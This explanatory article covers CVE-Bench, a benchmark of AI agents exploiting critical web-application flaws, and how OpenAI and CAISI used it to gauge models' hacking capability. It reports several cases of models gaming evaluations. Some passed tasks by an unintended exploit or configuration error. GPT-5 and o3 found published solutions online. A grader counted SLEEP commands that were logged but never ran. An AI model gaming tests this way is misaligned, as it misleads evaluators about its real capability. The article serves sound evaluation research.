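OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model released that November, cites the CVE-Bench paper among its seven references but none of the 2024 papers by Kang's group. Its only connection to the 2024 results is that the same group later built CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI adopted.

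*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is closely connected to the group's earlier work. The researchers tested the team of agents from the June 2024 paper on the new tasks, and they justify the benchmark partly by criticising the earlier test sets. They count 25 security flaws in those sets and call the range of tasks and attacks too limited to simulate real conditions. They also thank the US AI safety institute, since renamed CAISI, for contributing to the benchmark's development. This acknowledgement is firmer evidence of a link between the group and the institute than Kang's 2024 remark about NIST, the institute's parent body, because it records that the institute helped to build the test.

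### How CVE-Bench works

CVE-Bench contains 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications, including WordPress plugins, online shops and AI tools. All were rated critical, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10, and their CVE entries appeared between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The fixed dates were meant to stop the researchers from picking convenient examples, but some selection remained. Kang (2025) said in *CVE-Bench*, a talk that April, that the group had dropped about half of the candidates because it could not obtain the software or other necessary resources.

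For each flaw the researchers built an isolated copy of the vulnerable application and wrote a working exploit, to prove that the task was possible. This took between 5 and 24 hours of work per flaw. The agent then has to achieve any one of eight outcomes:

- make the site unresponsive
- read secret files
- create a file on the server
- read a protected database table
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
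- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program runs alongside each application and checks whether any of these has happened.

The benchmark has two settings. In the one-day setting, the agent receives the CVE description, and in the zero-day setting (again in Kang's looser sense), it gets only the general task and the application's address.

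Zhu and colleagues ran three scaffolds with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and gave each up to 30 steps per attempt. The best scaffold exploited up to 13% of the flaws within five attempts in the zero-day setting. For the best scaffold in the one-day setting, they report 25% in the paper's results and conclusion but 13% in its introduction. Both figures are far below the 87% reported in April 2024.

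### Why the score fell from 87%

A weaker model is unlikely to explain the fall, because GPT-4o was the newer one. Severity doesn't explain it either, since a critical rating indicates that a flaw is damaging and highly exploitable, which might make it easier to attack. The grading should also have helped the agents, because any of the eight outcomes counted. One agent was given the description of a flaw in a payroll program but passed by exploiting an easier one it found in the login form.

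The choice of tasks is the most plausible cause, and the one Kang emphasised. In his talk, he compared two zero-day results from his own lab. The team of agents from June 2024 had exploited up to 60% of 15 flaws, by his rounded figure, but success on CVE-Bench was only about 10%. He took the gap as a sign that test sets need to reflect real-world flaws.

The confidence intervals mostly support him. Thirteen percent of 40 is about five flaws, which gives a Wilson interval of about 5% to 26%. The interval for the team's first published result, 8 of 15, is 30% to 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The later version of the June paper has about 6 of 14, and its interval of 21% to 67% overlaps slightly with the 5% to 26% interval.

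Grading can also affect scores. Attackers often test whether they have access to a database by telling it to pause with the SLEEP command. Kang warned in his talk that a grader that only searches the database's logs for that word can be fooled, for instance by someone who tries to log in under the name "sleep". The grader in the first version of CVE-Bench had a similar but subtler fault. It looked for a SLEEP command in the logs, but a command can be logged without running. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that revise their own scaffolds, this fault could inflate measured performance by 32.5%.

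The figure comes from an audit in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes a checklist for tests of this kind. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang then described how they revised the tasks and infrastructure to close such loopholes.

### How OpenAI used it

OpenAI ran version 1.0 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the other six to its own systems. It used the zero-day setting and withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe each site from outside. It scored the model by pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt succeeds.

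The April 2024 figure of 87% was pass@5: an agent passed a task if any of five attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the two measures would be related by

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

In the April 2024 test, 40% of GPT-4's individual attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, that rate would give a 92% chance of at least one success in five, close to the 87% that Fang and colleagues observed. The February test's single-attempt rate of 42.7% would imply 94%, but the actual result was 73%. Attempts at the same flaw are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a site once will tend to misunderstand it again.

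OpenAI preferred pass@1 because it wanted to measure consistency. An attacker who needs many tries per site spends more and is easier to detect. Because OpenAI used a stricter measure and withheld the vulnerability descriptions, its scores are hard to compare with those of 2024, even when the numbers match. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about 80% on CVE-Bench, and VentureBeat reports that the later GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

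| Test and model | Flaws | CVE description | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 (April 2024) | 15 | Given | Best of five | 87% |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 (April 2024) | 15 | Withheld | Best of five | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o (2025) | 40 | Given | Best of five | Up to 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o (2025) | 40 | Withheld | Best of five | Up to 13% |
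| OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 34 | Withheld | One | About 80% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% is a much stronger result than GPT-4's 87%, because it had one attempt and no description, while GPT-4 had the description and up to five attempts. Faults in version 1.0 may account for some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score, but the audit's 32.5% can't simply be subtracted, because the size of the error depends on the agents and attacks.

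OpenAI gave CVE-Bench its own section in both the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex cards. For the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, *CyberEvolver* cites an OpenAI score of 90%, again on 34 tasks from version 1.0. Each task is worth about three percentage points, so the rise from 87% to 90% is about one more task solved.

### What the score counted for

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

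OpenAI identified three skills that severe past incidents had required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It used CVE-Bench to test consistency. The other two tests in the card were a set of capture-the-flag challenges and a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a longer attack. OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

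A poor score on Kang's benchmark, CVE-Bench, could count against a High rating, but a good score was not enough to establish one. OpenAI noted that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws it considered less broadly useful to attackers than those in operating systems. Its security experts regarded the tasks as relatively straightforward. The card describes the model's performance as strong but not consistent enough for High. It gives no pass mark for CVE-Bench, so outsiders cannot tell what score would have been sufficient.

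OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed all the evidence and recommended against a High classification. Part of that evidence came from Irregular, an outside security company whose results differed considerably from the CVE-Bench score. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as GPT-5, or slightly less so. The newer model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, whereas GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular could not fully use the model's ability to continue a task across several context windows (the limited stretches of text a model can work with at once), and OpenAI credited that ability for much of the improvement on its own tests. The scaffold affected the result in 2025, as it had in Kang's experiments.

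### How CAISI used it

CAISI has its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, with some of the public tasks and some private ones. Private tasks help because a model cannot have seen their solutions in its training data. CAISI also gives the agent a copy of the target's source code, which OpenAI did not do, so their scores are not comparable.

CAISI very probably used CVE-Bench in its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025. The evaluation was based on 19 benchmarks, but CAISI did not name the cyber tests in its announcement. When it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that December, it listed CVE-Bench scores for the same three DeepSeek models and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for the method.

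| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

In CAISI's December figures, Opus 4 and GPT-5 score nearly the same on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 scores much higher on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. How the two models compare therefore depends on which test is used.

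CAISI used the scores to compare American and Chinese models, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model by 30 percentage points on CVE-Bench, and CAISI reported that the gaps were widest on software engineering and cyber tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". The 2024 papers were instead about what attackers might do with such models, regardless of where the models came from.

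CAISI later checked its records for cheating and found that several models had passed some CVE-Bench tasks without exploiting the intended flaw. It planned to adopt the fixes from the updated benchmark. On Cybench, CAISI's transcripts allowed it to identify three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding a published solution online, and one of o3, another OpenAI model, doing the same. Rohlf had complained that GPT-4 could have looked up its exploits in 2024, but nobody outside Kang's group had the transcripts of those tests to check.

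### Tests with other roots

Most of the other hacking tests are based on capture-the-flag competitions, in which human hackers break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Grading is easy because the submitted string is either right or wrong. *Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper cited by Zhu and colleagues, tested language models on capture-the-flag challenges before Kang's group published anything on hacking.

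Cybench consists of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes it as widely adopted by AI companies. The documented borrowing runs from Cybench to Kang's group, which matched Cybench's 40 tasks when it built CVE-Bench and tested Cybench's agent on the new benchmark. The agent did much worse than the other two scaffolds. Zhu and colleagues explain that it was designed for tasks with a clear target, whereas CVE-Bench requires more exploration.

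OpenAI assembles its own challenges from public competitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The scoring was more lenient than for CVE-Bench, because OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. OpenAI also built its own cyber range, which it introduced in April 2025.

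The UK's AI safety institute published an evaluation update in May 2024, a month after Kang's one-day paper, but the timing is not evidence that the paper led to the update. Ian Hogarth shared the paper, according to a second-hand report, but that report is not about how the institute tests models. Without a document that connects the institute's test design to Kang, its evaluations are best treated as parallel work. The same applies to OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests and cyber range.

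### From single flaws to whole attacks

By 2026 CVE-Bench could do little to distinguish the strongest models, since a score of 90% leaves only about three of its 34 tasks unsolved. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, its results table included only one cyber benchmark, a capture-the-flag set called CTF-Archive-Diamond. The Decoder lists three other benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. One of them, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The model scored 39.5% on it, which leaves a good deal of room to measure further progress.

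Evaluators have also turned to longer attacks. The UK institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. Later that year, CAISI and the UK institute jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

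Kang's 15 flaws were separate tasks, each with a known target, and failing one had no effect on the next. They therefore could not measure whether an agent can complete a long attack across several machines. On a cyber range, the agent has to find its own way from one machine to another, keep track of what it has learned and use passwords it stole earlier. A single mistake can end the attack. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 87% of the time and gets one try per step. Its chance of completing 32 steps is then 0.87³², or about 1%. To complete the attack half the time, it would need a success rate of nearly 98% per step. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry and recover from errors. A range also tests that ability to recover, which a list of separate flaws mostly does not.

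Ranges have their own weaknesses. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight scenarios on OpenAI's range in November 2025 and failed one. It got a partial result on the other by exploiting an unintended configuration error. OpenAI acknowledged that the range had no defenders to notice and stop an attack, and less clutter than a network in real use. A model that succeeds there might still fail against a company with a competent security team.

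OpenAI said in the same card that it expected its models to cross the High threshold soon. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution in that model's system card (February 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the level above High. CVE-Bench alone could not have justified that classification, because OpenAI had already said that excelling on CVE-Bench, the capture-the-flag set and the range together would not be enough even for High.
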